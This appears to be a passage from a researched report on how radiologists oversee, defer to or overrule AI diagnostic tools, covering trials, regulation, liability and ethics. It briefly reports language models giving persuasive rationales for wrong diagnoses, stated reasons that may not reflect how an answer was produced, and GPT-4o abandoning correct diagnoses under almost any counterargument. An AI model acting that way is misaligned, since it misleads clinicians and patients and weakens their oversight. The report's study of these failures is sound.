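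The 24 cases with a single, correct location and the 13 cancers that the original service had found are the most likely to have been rejected without good reason. But using human second readers did not prevent the dismissal of cancers found at the original screen. The pairs in the human arm dismissed about 26 of those 352 cancers, almost the same number as in the AI arm.

Arbitrators were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. About three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in that arm. As in GEMINI, seeing that an area had not changed since an earlier mammogram may have reassured the arbitrators, who knew that the AI could not make this comparison.

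False marks may also have contributed, because a correct box is easier to dismiss when the one next to it is clearly a mistake. The AI placed an average of 1.27 boxes in the wrong location in the overruled cases, compared with 0.52 across all women with cancer. Part of that difference is unavoidable, since a case in which the AI missed the location must contain at least one wrong box.

By the end of the study, 15 of the 21 readers who completed a survey "somewhat trusted" the AI, and two trusted it very much or not at all. Twelve said it was unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications, small deposits of calcium that are often harmless. Twelve also said it was unreliable when earlier images were available.

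Their scepticism was useful in most cases. The AI wrongly flagged 3,124 healthy women whose cases went to arbitration, and the pairs correctly overruled it for 2,307 of them (73.8%). Including the 93 cancers, the pairs overruled 2,400 recalls and were right about 96% of the time. Still, about one in 26 of the women whose recalls they overruled had or developed cancer, more than twice the rate of about one in 63 for the whole study.

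A service could use that difference without recalling all 2,400 women. Warren and colleagues suggest earlier follow-up or additional imaging for certain groups, and the women in overruled cases would be an obvious group to study. They also suggest showing the AI's confidence for each box. Without it, the arbitrators could not tell a finding that barely crossed the AI's threshold from one with a very high score. Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement relies on a second human opinion, but that alone was not enough here, because two humans agreed on each of these 93 overrides.

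### Errors labelled as AI or human

The London arbitrators always knew which opinion came from the AI, so we can't tell from their decisions whether they objected to its source or its content. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. This experiment is separate from the review of 13 screening studies that Sossavi also led.

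Four radiologists each examined mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Before deciding, they saw the marks of a first reader, randomly either an AI or one of five other radiologists. The software displayed both kinds of marks as identical boxes and revealed their source in a random half of the cases. As second readers, the four radiologists could accept, dismiss or add marks, and their decisions were final.

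| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 83.6% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Human first readers alone, average | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Final decision when the AI read first | 85.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Final decision when a human read first | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

The paper's abstract presents the third row as the AI's own performance, but the figures shown here come from the results section. The distinction shows how much the second readers contributed. When the AI read first, they raised specificity by eight points, but this was not enough to make up for the AI's false alarms.

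Sossavi and colleagues compared how second readers responded to first opinions from an AI and from a human, adjusting for whether the first opinion was correct. The odds of a correct final decision (the chance of a correct decision divided by the chance of an incorrect one) were about 2.1 times as high when the AI had read first, mostly because second readers removed the AI's false alarms.

The second readers may have been more critical of the AI, or its errors may have been easier to recognise. The second readers removed 63% of its false marks on large benign calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. If human first readers rarely mark obviously harmless calcifications, second readers would correct the AI more often than human first readers even if they judged both by the same standard.

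Second readers corrected errors more often when they knew who the first reader was (19.1% of cases) than when they did not (13.6%). This supports telling clinicians where an opinion comes from, though the evidence comes from only four radiologists.

The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a human first reader had marked. Prejudice against the AI can't fully explain this, because in six of the 13 cases the second reader did not know the source of the mark. Most of these cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. The AI's false marks may also have distracted the readers.

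Sossavi and colleagues point to similar evidence from the ScreenTrustCAD trial, where AI flags carried less weight in consensus discussions than radiologists' flags did. In their own experiment, 39% of the women had cancer, a higher share than readers would see in practice, and the readers had no earlier mammograms. The experiment is therefore more useful for comparing the two kinds of first reader than for predicting error rates in a clinic.

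In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, radiologists were slightly more confident in their diagnoses when advice was labeled as coming from AI rather than from a human, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale. Physicians from other specialties showed no clear difference.

### Five years of pulmonary embolism scans

These experiments were too short to show how clinicians change as they get used to an AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed radiologists at a large US health system for about five years after it introduced an AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Their data cover 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, including 62,915 from the period with AI.

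When the AI detected a possible clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious area. The radiologist still made the diagnosis and signed the report. But the alert usually arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so the AI worked more as an aid during reading than as triage.

The radiologists and the AI agreed on 96.7% of scans, mostly because neither found a clot. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year. This fell to about 12% by the second year and then roughly stabilised. Throughout, radiologists diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of the scans where the AI had found none.

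Radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right and stopped rejecting its correct findings, or they may have begun to defer to it and accept its wrong findings too. The fall in rejections fits both explanations. Suppose, for example, that the AI flags 100 scans each year and 85 of those patients have a clot.

| | First year | Second year, if radiologists learn | Second year, if they defer |
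|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags rejected, out of 85 | 18 | 0 | 7 |
| False flags rejected, out of 15 | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| Rejection rate | 30% | 12% | 12% |

If the radiologists learn, they make 18 fewer errors than before and still catch most of the AI's false alarms. If they defer, they make 11 fewer errors on correct flags but seven more on false ones. Deference still reduces total errors in this example because the AI is right much more often than it is wrong. Deference would do more harm if the AI's accuracy later declined, since the radiologists would be less likely to notice.

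Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had no independent diagnosis to check the disagreements against, and they leave the question open. Some of their other results are relevant, but none settles it.

The average rate at which radiologists diagnosed clots missed by the AI held steady. This is evidence that radiologists did not generally surrender their judgment, because one who simply copied the AI would stop making such diagnoses. However, the rate fell among typical radiologists, while others who remained willing to disagree with the AI kept the average steady.

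Radiologists also differed greatly from one another. The median radiologist rejected about 20% of positive findings at the start and none by the fifth year. Among those who disagreed most often (the 95th percentile), the rate fell from 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50%. That rise doesn't look like steadily growing deference, but the radiologists at the top of the range may have changed from year to year. Some radiologists also read only a few scans with positive findings, so their rates are unreliable.

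Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tracked how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image behind an alert. Radiologists who did so for about a quarter of the alerts rejected 9% of positive findings. Those who rarely did so (8% of alerts) and those who did so most often (45%) both rejected about 19%, possibly for different reasons. Those who rarely did so may have ignored the alerts, while those who did so most often may have examined them critically. Cursor movement is an imperfect measure of attention, however, because a radiologist can study the scan without moving the cursor over the alert.

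Both learning and deference should have led to more diagnoses. The AI flagged 10.7% of scans, so accepting an extra 18% of its flags would add about two diagnoses per 100 scans. Yet the share of scans with a diagnosed clot showed no discernible change. Monthly rates varied between 7% and 14%, which could hide an increase of that size. Some of the fall in rejections may also have come from changes in the patients, the radiologists or the AI's alerts. For example, emergency departments supplied 56% of scans before the AI was introduced and 75% afterwards. Fear of liability for a missed clot may have encouraged radiologists to agree with the AI.

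Follow-up scans provide a little evidence about who was right. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, so radiologists had few opportunities to learn from one. Among patients whose radiologist had initially rejected the AI's positive finding, radiologist and AI agreed that there was no clot on 65% of the later scans and that there was one on 31%. Judging from these percentages, the group had only about 26 patients. A clot on the second scan may have formed after the first, so the 31% figure doesn't show how often the original rejection was wrong.

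When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, both found no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans. The first diagnosis may have been mistaken, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

The health system could test the two explanations. Independent experts could reread a random sample of flagged scans from the first and later years without seeing the AI's output or the original report. If radiologists had learned, they would be rejecting fewer correct flags but just as many false ones. If they were deferring to the AI, they would be rejecting fewer of both.

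### Persuasive reasons for a wrong diagnosis

The systems in these studies mostly showed radiologists a location. A language model also gives reasons, which could help a clinician decide whether to follow it. A Seoul National University Hospital study, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, examined whether better reasons lead to better choices, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*.

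In RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays and other scans, first without help and later with suggestions from one of two models, assigned at random. One, a version of GPT-5, worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right in 76% of cases. The other, GPT-4o, worked from the images themselves and was right in only 27%. Because GPT-4o was so often wrong, the researchers could often observe what readers did with wrong advice.

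Better rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept an incorrect one (odds ratio 1.71). If a reader originally had a 30% chance of accepting an incorrect suggestion, that increase would raise it to about 42%.

In one case, a 61-year-old man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection. Three of the five readers initially chose another diagnosis. The model suggested mucormycosis and gave an excellent rationale based on the pattern and rapid progression of the lung damage, and all five readers then chose correctly. In another case, a 50-year-old woman had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, with a rationale that scored four out of five for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the suggestion.

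The researchers did not assign good and bad rationales to the same suggestion at random. Some wrong diagnoses are easier to defend because they fit the images well, and they might have tempted readers even without a rationale. The 1.71 may therefore partly reflect how difficult the cases were. RT Medical notes that the cases came from a teaching platform, which tends to favour unusual ones.

Expertise multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 0.54, which would reduce the 30% chance in the earlier example to about 19%. Less experienced readers, who have the most to gain from a good explanation, were therefore also the most likely to accept wrong suggestions. Readers who were more confident in their own diagnosis were also less likely to accept a wrong suggestion, but the effect was smaller (odds multiplied by 0.80).

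The form of an explanation may matter as much as its quality. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied this in radiology in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of their work, reports that physicians were most accurate and relied on the model's advice more appropriately when it showed its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong advice when the model gave a list of possible diagnoses, the format most familiar to them. A list gives physicians much less to check than step-by-step reasoning, where they can compare each step with the image and may find one that doesn't fit.

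## What final authority means and who holds it

In most of these studies, the clinician officially made the final decision and could follow or override the AI. But a hospital can formally give a clinician that authority while an AI determines almost every result, and a court may later blame someone who had very little control over the outcome.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Its examples come from business, where top executives have the right to reject a division's project but often approve whatever the division proposes because the division knows more about it.

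Responsibility is a duty to do a task properly and to answer for how it was done. Legal liability is an obligation to compensate someone for harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that in both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues generally has to prove that the clinician owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. A radiologist who skips an image that turns out to be normal has failed in a responsibility but isn't liable, because nobody was harmed.

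### How an AI gains real authority

Aghion and Tirole model a principal, who has formal authority, and an agent, who makes proposals. The principal finds out which option is best with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. A principal who knows the best option chooses it. One who doesn't know accepts an informed agent's proposal, because choosing blindly could be worse. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. The principal's expected payoff is

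E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the value of the best option, α is the share of that value the principal can expect from the agent's preferred option, and g(E) is the cost of becoming informed. A small increase in E gains the principal B × (1 − e·α) per unit, so she stops investigating once the extra effort costs more than that.

Suppose the principal is a radiologist and the agent is an AI that always offers an answer, so e is 1. If accepting the AI's answers gives 90% of B, the value of a perfect reading, then checking them can add at most 10% of B. If the AI improves so that accepting its answers gives 99% of B, checking can add at most 1%. The radiologist then has less reason to check, and the AI gains real authority without any change in the rules. An AI has no interests of its own, so α here reflects its accuracy rather than a conflict of interest.

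Aghion and Tirole also show that overload and urgency shift real authority to the agent, and radiologists often face both. Timing also matters, because company directors who get involved only after the annual report is finished usually have to accept it. A radiologist who first opens a case when the AI's report is complete is in a similar position, but can still look at the images.

### Unread drafts and second readings

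A radiologist who signs AI-drafted chest X-ray reports without opening the images gives final approval but no oversight. Companies are already developing AI that drafts such reports. Aidoc (2026) promises "clinician oversight and final approval" with its report-drafting AI, First Read. The company announced in June that the FDA had granted First Read a Breakthrough Device Designation, which can speed up the agency's review but doesn't permit sales.

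This radiologist has formal authority, but the AI has all the real authority. The share of drafts that a radiologist changes can't show this, and neither can an override rate. A hospital could instead test its radiologists on old cases, with errors added to some of the drafts, and count how many of the errors they correct.

Suppose an AI scores mammograms and decides which ones get a second human reading, as in the MASAI trial. The radiologist who reads a low-scoring mammogram decides whether to recall the woman, and the AI takes no part in that decision. But the AI has real authority over whether a second person reads it, while the screening programme has formal authority because it chose the score threshold.

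| | Radiologist signs AI drafts unread | AI decides who gets a second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | Radiologist | Radiologist over recalls, programme over second readings |
| Real authority | AI | Radiologist over recalls, AI over second readings within the programme's threshold |
| Responsibility for a missed cancer | Radiologist for not looking, and the hospital if it left too little time | Radiologist for the reading, programme for the threshold, developer for the AI's performance |
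| Who might be liable | Radiologist, possibly the hospital | Any of the three, or nobody if all acted reasonably |

In the United States, the radiologist is legally responsible for acting on an AI's mistakes, according to Zimmer (2025) in *Defining Role*. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

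### The FDA's test: can the clinician review the basis?

US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as heart tracings.
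2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Every AI that reads scans or slides fails the first criterion, so it remains a device. A language model that suggests diagnoses from a written history might qualify for the exemption. Software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a proposed report can also avoid FDA enforcement, but the FDA actively oversees it as a device if it analyses the image itself, as an AI that drafts reports from X-rays does.

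The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected patient information. A general description helps a physician decide whether to use a tool, but judging a single recommendation requires details about the case. Judging a language model's recommendation is even harder, because the reasons it writes may not be what produced its answer.

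The FDA doesn't think clinicians can properly review a recommendation in an emergency, when they have little time and automation bias is stronger. Software that predicts a patient's general risk of heart trouble might be exempt from enforcement, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours isn't. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency moved this restriction from the third criterion to the fourth but still didn't define "time critical".

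The guidance isn't binding, and it determines which software the FDA regulates, not who must make a diagnosis. An AI that fails the criteria can still work alone if the agency authorises it as a device. Meeting the criteria also doesn't show that clinicians actually review anything. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises the work of the legal scholar Nicholson Price, who argues that most clinicians lack the time or expertise for such reviews.

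### European oversight, professional rules and state laws

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stop the system and to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

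These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 will give clinicians the ability to override an AI, but it won't guarantee them enough time to decide whether they should.

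The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US physicians, said in 2024 that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. For autonomous systems, however, the American Medical Association says developers should accept liability for misdiagnoses and carry insurance.

Since September 2025, Texas has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they act within their licence, review every record created with AI to the medical board's standards and tell the patient about the AI. A Texas radiologist who signed AI drafts without reading them would break the law even if every draft were correct. California's 2025 law requires a physician or another qualified clinician to make any decision by a health insurer to refuse care as medically unnecessary, but it doesn't regulate how a radiologist reads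 a scan.

### Systems that can finish a case alone

A few AI systems can complete a case without a clinician reading the image. The main US example is IDx-DR, a retinopathy screening system now sold as LumineticsCore. In Europe, Oxipit's ChestLink handles normal chest X-rays, and the Berlin company Vara received permission for breast screening in September 2026.

| System | What the AI may conclude | What goes to a human |
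|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore | No moderate-to-severe diabetic retinopathy, repeat the examination in 12 months | Patients with a positive result, who see an eye-care professional |
| ChestLink | The chest X-ray is normal | X-rays that may be abnormal or are complex |
| Vara's autonomous triage | The screening mammogram is clearly normal | Every other mammogram, which at least one radiologist reads |

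Keen reports in *Automation, not replacement* that ChestLink identifies normal X-rays with 99.9% precision. If this means that 99.9% of the X-rays it clears are normal, about one in every 1,000 it clears has an abnormality that nobody will look for. That share would be higher in a hospital where more patients are seriously ill.

Vara's certificate is a CE mark, which allows a company to sell a device in the EU. It covers organised screening but not women with symptoms. Vara says that any rollout will follow national guidelines and each country's readiness, so the certificate doesn't oblige a screening programme to let the AI work alone. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the company's main study, PRAIM, tested a different way of using the AI. PRAIM's higher detection rate therefore doesn't show what happens when nobody reads the mammograms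 the AI has cleared.

Vara attributes its certification largely to ATMON, a system that monitors changes in the mammography equipment and in daily performance signals. If those signals go outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full radiologist reading. The company claims that this provides the continuous human oversight the AI Act will require. This is questionable because software does much of the monitoring, and nobody is present to override the AI when it clears an individual mammogram. Monitoring can catch a fault that affects many images, such as a changed scanner setting, but probably not one unusual tumour.

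Who is liable for these systems' errors is less settled than what the systems are permitted to do. LumineticsCore's developer has said that it accepts liability for the AI's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. A physician could still be liable for other failures, such as not referring a patient with a positive result. In Europe, a revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't negligent. But a missed cancer doesn't by itself prove a defect, since every reader misses some. A programme could also face a claim over its choice of threshold or its monitoring.

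Recent US clearances have kept radiology AI in an assisting role. In September 2026, the FDA cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray system as an aid that detects and locates suspected abnormalities (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). Two Qure.ai chest CT products, whose clearances were announced on 30 November, help physicians assess lung nodules and measure calcium in the heart's arteries (*Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances*, 2026). When a radiologist disagrees with such a product, the radiologist makes the final decision and may later have to defend it in court.

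### How mock jurors judge disagreement with an AI

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues studied how jurors might view such a radiologist. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits, one over a brain bleed that a radiologist had missed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI had been involved, whether it had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed.

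| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |

The radiologist made the same error in every case, but lost far more support when the AI had found the bleed. An AI that also missed the bleed offered the radiologist little protection, and the six-point difference from the cases without AI could be due to chance.

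In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein explains that showing participants the AI's error rate also helped radiologists who had wrongly disagreed with the AI. He suspects that people think AI is almost magically accurate until they see how often it is wrong. This explanation fits a radiologist who contradicted the AI better than one who agreed with it. When the radiologist and the AI both missed the bleed, participants may have taken the AI's error rate as a sign that the bleed was hard to see.

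Hindsight probably adds to the penalty. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as observing that jurors find it hard to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out to them. An AI's mark points it out before the trial begins. Jurors also never see the many correct overrides. Almost all of the London arbitrators' overrides were correct, but only the women whose cancers they dismissed would have had reason to sue over a missed diagnosis.

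In a later experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same group tested whether the order of work matters. All 282 participants read about a 50-year-old emergency patient with a brain bleed. The AI flagged the scan, but the radiologist found no bleeding. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it.

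Among participants told that the radiologist read the scan once, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of those told that the radiologist read it twice. Participants judged the radiologist less harshly after two readings, even though the radiologist missed the bleed both times. They may have seen the independent first reading as evidence of care. The experiment can't show whether the second reading mattered or only that the radiologist gave an opinion before seeing the AI's.

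Bernstein sees a trade-off for hospitals, because two readings take longer but may reduce liability. Participants in both experiments read short descriptions. Real jurors hear competing experts and deliberate together, so the size of these effects in court is uncertain.

### When the AI's findings stay on file

Some hospitals permanently store the AI's marks with a patient's images, where a lawyer could later find them. In a pilot experiment, Bernstein and colleagues tested how this affects the errors radiologists make when looking for lung cancer on chest X-rays. They told some radiologists that the hospital would keep the AI's findings, and others that it would delete any findings they rejected. According to Watts, an imaging professional who founded an AI company, incorrect AI results misled radiologists less often when they expected the hospital to delete rejected findings.

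The prospect of a permanent record may make a radiologist accept a finding they would otherwise dismiss. A box around the suspicious area had the opposite effect and improved radiologists' performance even when the AI was wrong. Watts suggests that the box let them check one exact spot and reject the finding with more confidence.

Watts recommends deleting AI findings that radiologists reject, and once chose to delete older software's marks across a system of 19 hospitals. But a hospital that deletes these findings can't find out which overrides were mistakes, and an injured patient loses evidence. The hospital could store the findings separately for quality checks, but radiologists might feel the same pressure if they thought a court could obtain them.

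### Following or ignoring the AI to avoid blame

Legal scholars have worried that liability would make physicians ignore useful AI advice that departs from standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries.

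Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after a physician chose her chemotherapy dose. They rated how reasonable the choice was, from 1 to 7. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | What the AI recommended | US public | German physicians | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The same dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
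| Standard | A nonstandard dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | The same dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | The standard dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Every group gave the physician a higher average rating for the same dose when the AI had recommended it. The difference was statistically significant in four of the six comparisons. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, participants judged accepting and rejecting its advice about equally reasonable. Physicians therefore have less reason to ignore unusual advice for fear of liability than the scholars expected. However, these ratings concern treatment, and diagnosis differs because later tests may show who was right.

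Liability seems to push radiologists towards accepting an AI's positive findings. A jury may judge a radiologist who dismissed a correct flag more harshly than one who never used AI, while patients are less likely to sue over an unnecessary test than over a missed diagnosis. Berlin found that most radiology malpractice suits in Cook County, Illinois, concerned missed diagnoses.

Liability gives radiologists much less reason to accept an AI's negative result than a positive one. Half of the mock jurors still sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, so a radiologist who suspects a bleed is legally safer reporting it. The legally safest course is then to report anything that either the radiologist or the AI flags, even though this adds many false alarms.

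Radiologists could also avoid the AI penalty by not using AI or by ignoring its output. Those who do use it may save little time if they remain responsible for its errors. The Mayo Clinic radiologist Bradley Erickson told Zimmer that he reads each case as he did before, then reads the AI's output and tries to work out the cause of any mistake.

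## Should the clinician always have the last word?

The case for giving clinicians final authority over a diagnosis rests on four claims:

1. The clinician knows things about the patient that the AI was not given.
2. Patients and courts can hold the clinician answerable for a mistake.
3. The clinician can give the patient reasons for the diagnosis.
4. The clinician can catch the AI's errors.

These claims are different reasons for giving clinicians final authority. A clinician could be fully accountable and explain every decision well, yet still make diagnoses less accurate by overruling a more accurate AI.

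### What the clinician knows

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) describe a hypothetical case of a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung, a history of bleeding from the gut and chronic kidney disease. An AI that performs about as well as clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The patient's doctor, Dr Parker, prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. She can see that the patient is stable, and the patient has told her about a bad experience with blood thinners. Guidelines don't settle the question, because such small clots don't always need treatment.

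A hospital could give the AI much of this information, and each addition would shrink the clinician's advantage. For example, a physician can type the patient's worries into a language model, and a developer can design an image classifier that also uses earlier mammograms.

Pozzi and colleagues reply that some of what a patient conveys doesn't fit the categories an AI can process, and that experienced clinicians also have knowledge they can't easily put into words. This reply is more convincing for treatment than for diagnosis, because a patient's fears can affect which treatment is right but not what the scan shows. Dr Parker and the AI agree that there is a clot but disagree about whether to risk bleeding, and that decision depends partly on what the patient most wants to avoid.

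Dr Parker might also settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the AI had proposed. A rule that requires choosing either her proposal or the AI's would exclude that compromise.

### Who answers for a mistake

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that someone must be able to take responsibility for a diagnosis, and that an AI can't. They imagine a physician who asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees but dies before the two can discuss the case. In their view, the physician must not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. A physician whose AI disagrees is in a similar position.

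The analogy shows that the physician has to take responsibility for the final decision, but not that the physician should stick to the original diagnosis. The colleague's opinion is still good evidence, and a patient would want the physician to take it seriously.

Institutions can also take responsibility. Physicians prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, and compensation rules partly address the resulting harm. An AI developer could accept liability in the same way, as the maker of LumineticsCore says it does. Kempt and Nagel respond that a physician still has to make a diagnosis, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for a mistake. But a patient may reasonably prefer a lower chance of misdiagnosis to having someone to blame.

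### Reasons for the patient

Physicians explain a diagnosis by citing evidence and medical theory, and a colleague can challenge either. An image classifier relies on correlations in its training data. Some methods estimate which features of an image most affected the classifier's output, but Kempt and Nagel argue that the physician then has to supply the medical meaning, so the resulting explanation is the physician's interpretation and not the AI's reasons.

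Human explanations have weaknesses too. *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment* reports focus groups in which some participants questioned whether human decisions are necessarily more transparent or reliable than AI's. A radiologist who recognises a tumour at a glance may work out the reasons afterwards.

Language models have also weakened part of the argument, because they can state reasons and respond to objections. But their responses aren't necessarily sensible. In the experiments by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o gave up correct diagnoses when given almost any argument against them, so a physician would have learned very little from winning a debate with it.

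Even if only clinicians can explain a diagnosis properly, it doesn't follow that they should be able to overrule the AI. A clinician could tell the patient what the AI found, how often it is right about such scans and what the clinician sees in the image. This explanation would be honest, but a clinician who believed the AI was wrong might find it hard to recommend treatment based on its finding.

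### Catching the AI's errors

The claim that clinicians will catch errors is the easiest to test, and it often fails. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in their commentary *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that human vigilance is too unreliable to keep medical AI safe, and they suggest designs that would support that vigilance. A brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes one reason, vigilance decrement. If an AI rarely makes errors, clinicians may become less watchful and miss the few that occur.

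Suppose a radiologist reads 50 scans a day with an AI that is wrong once in 200 scans. The radiologist would get one wrong answer every four working days, among 199 correct ones. With a better AI, errors would be rarer and probably harder to notice. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argues that human review often turns into cursory approval because of time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints.

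Clinicians may take the moral and legal blame when an automated system fails, even if they had limited control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which remained full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but points out that designers had left them with misleading information and managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters.

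*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule with ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's assessment could lead to unnecessary and harmful care. Overriding it means documenting and justifying the decision not to biopsy, and risking liability if the nodule turns out to be cancer. The clinician has the right to decide, but may know very little about why the AI flagged this nodule.

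Defenders of clinician authority can reply that hospitals should make oversight work instead of abandoning it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four requirements: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. Meeting these requirements would make it fairer to blame the clinician, who would have more control. It wouldn't necessarily keep the clinician vigilant, since attention can fade even with plenty of time.

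### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel propose a compromise called the rule of disagreement. The physician may proceed if the AI confirms their diagnosis, but must get another physician's opinion if the AI contradicts it.

Two physicians who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they realise that they need more evidence. Kempt and Nagel argue that a physician can't do this with an AI, and so can neither refute its opinion nor properly justify ignoring it. Bringing in another physician makes a real discussion possible.

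The rule depends on the physician making a diagnosis first. Kempt and Nagel worry that physicians will see the AI's answer and then construct a diagnosis to match, so they suggest software that responds only after the physician has given an opinion. If the AI is a language model, the software should also hide the physician's opinion from it until it has answered.

In their paper's introduction, Kempt and Nagel require another physician only if the AI's diagnosis deviates "too far" from the first physician's, but they don't define "too far". If a language model lists five possible diagnoses and the physician's is second, a hospital would have to decide whether that counts as disagreement. Kempt and Nagel also describe the other physician as breaking the tie, while leaving the final diagnosis to the physician in charge. These conflict if the other physician sides with the AI.

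Kempt and Nagel don't expect the rule to cause deskilling (losing a skill by relying on a tool), because physicians would still make the initial diagnoses and settle disagreements. They admit that the rule sacrifices some of the AI's speed and doesn't help places without doctors. They would allow laypeople in those places to use a suitable AI, because the need for care outweighs concerns about responsibility.

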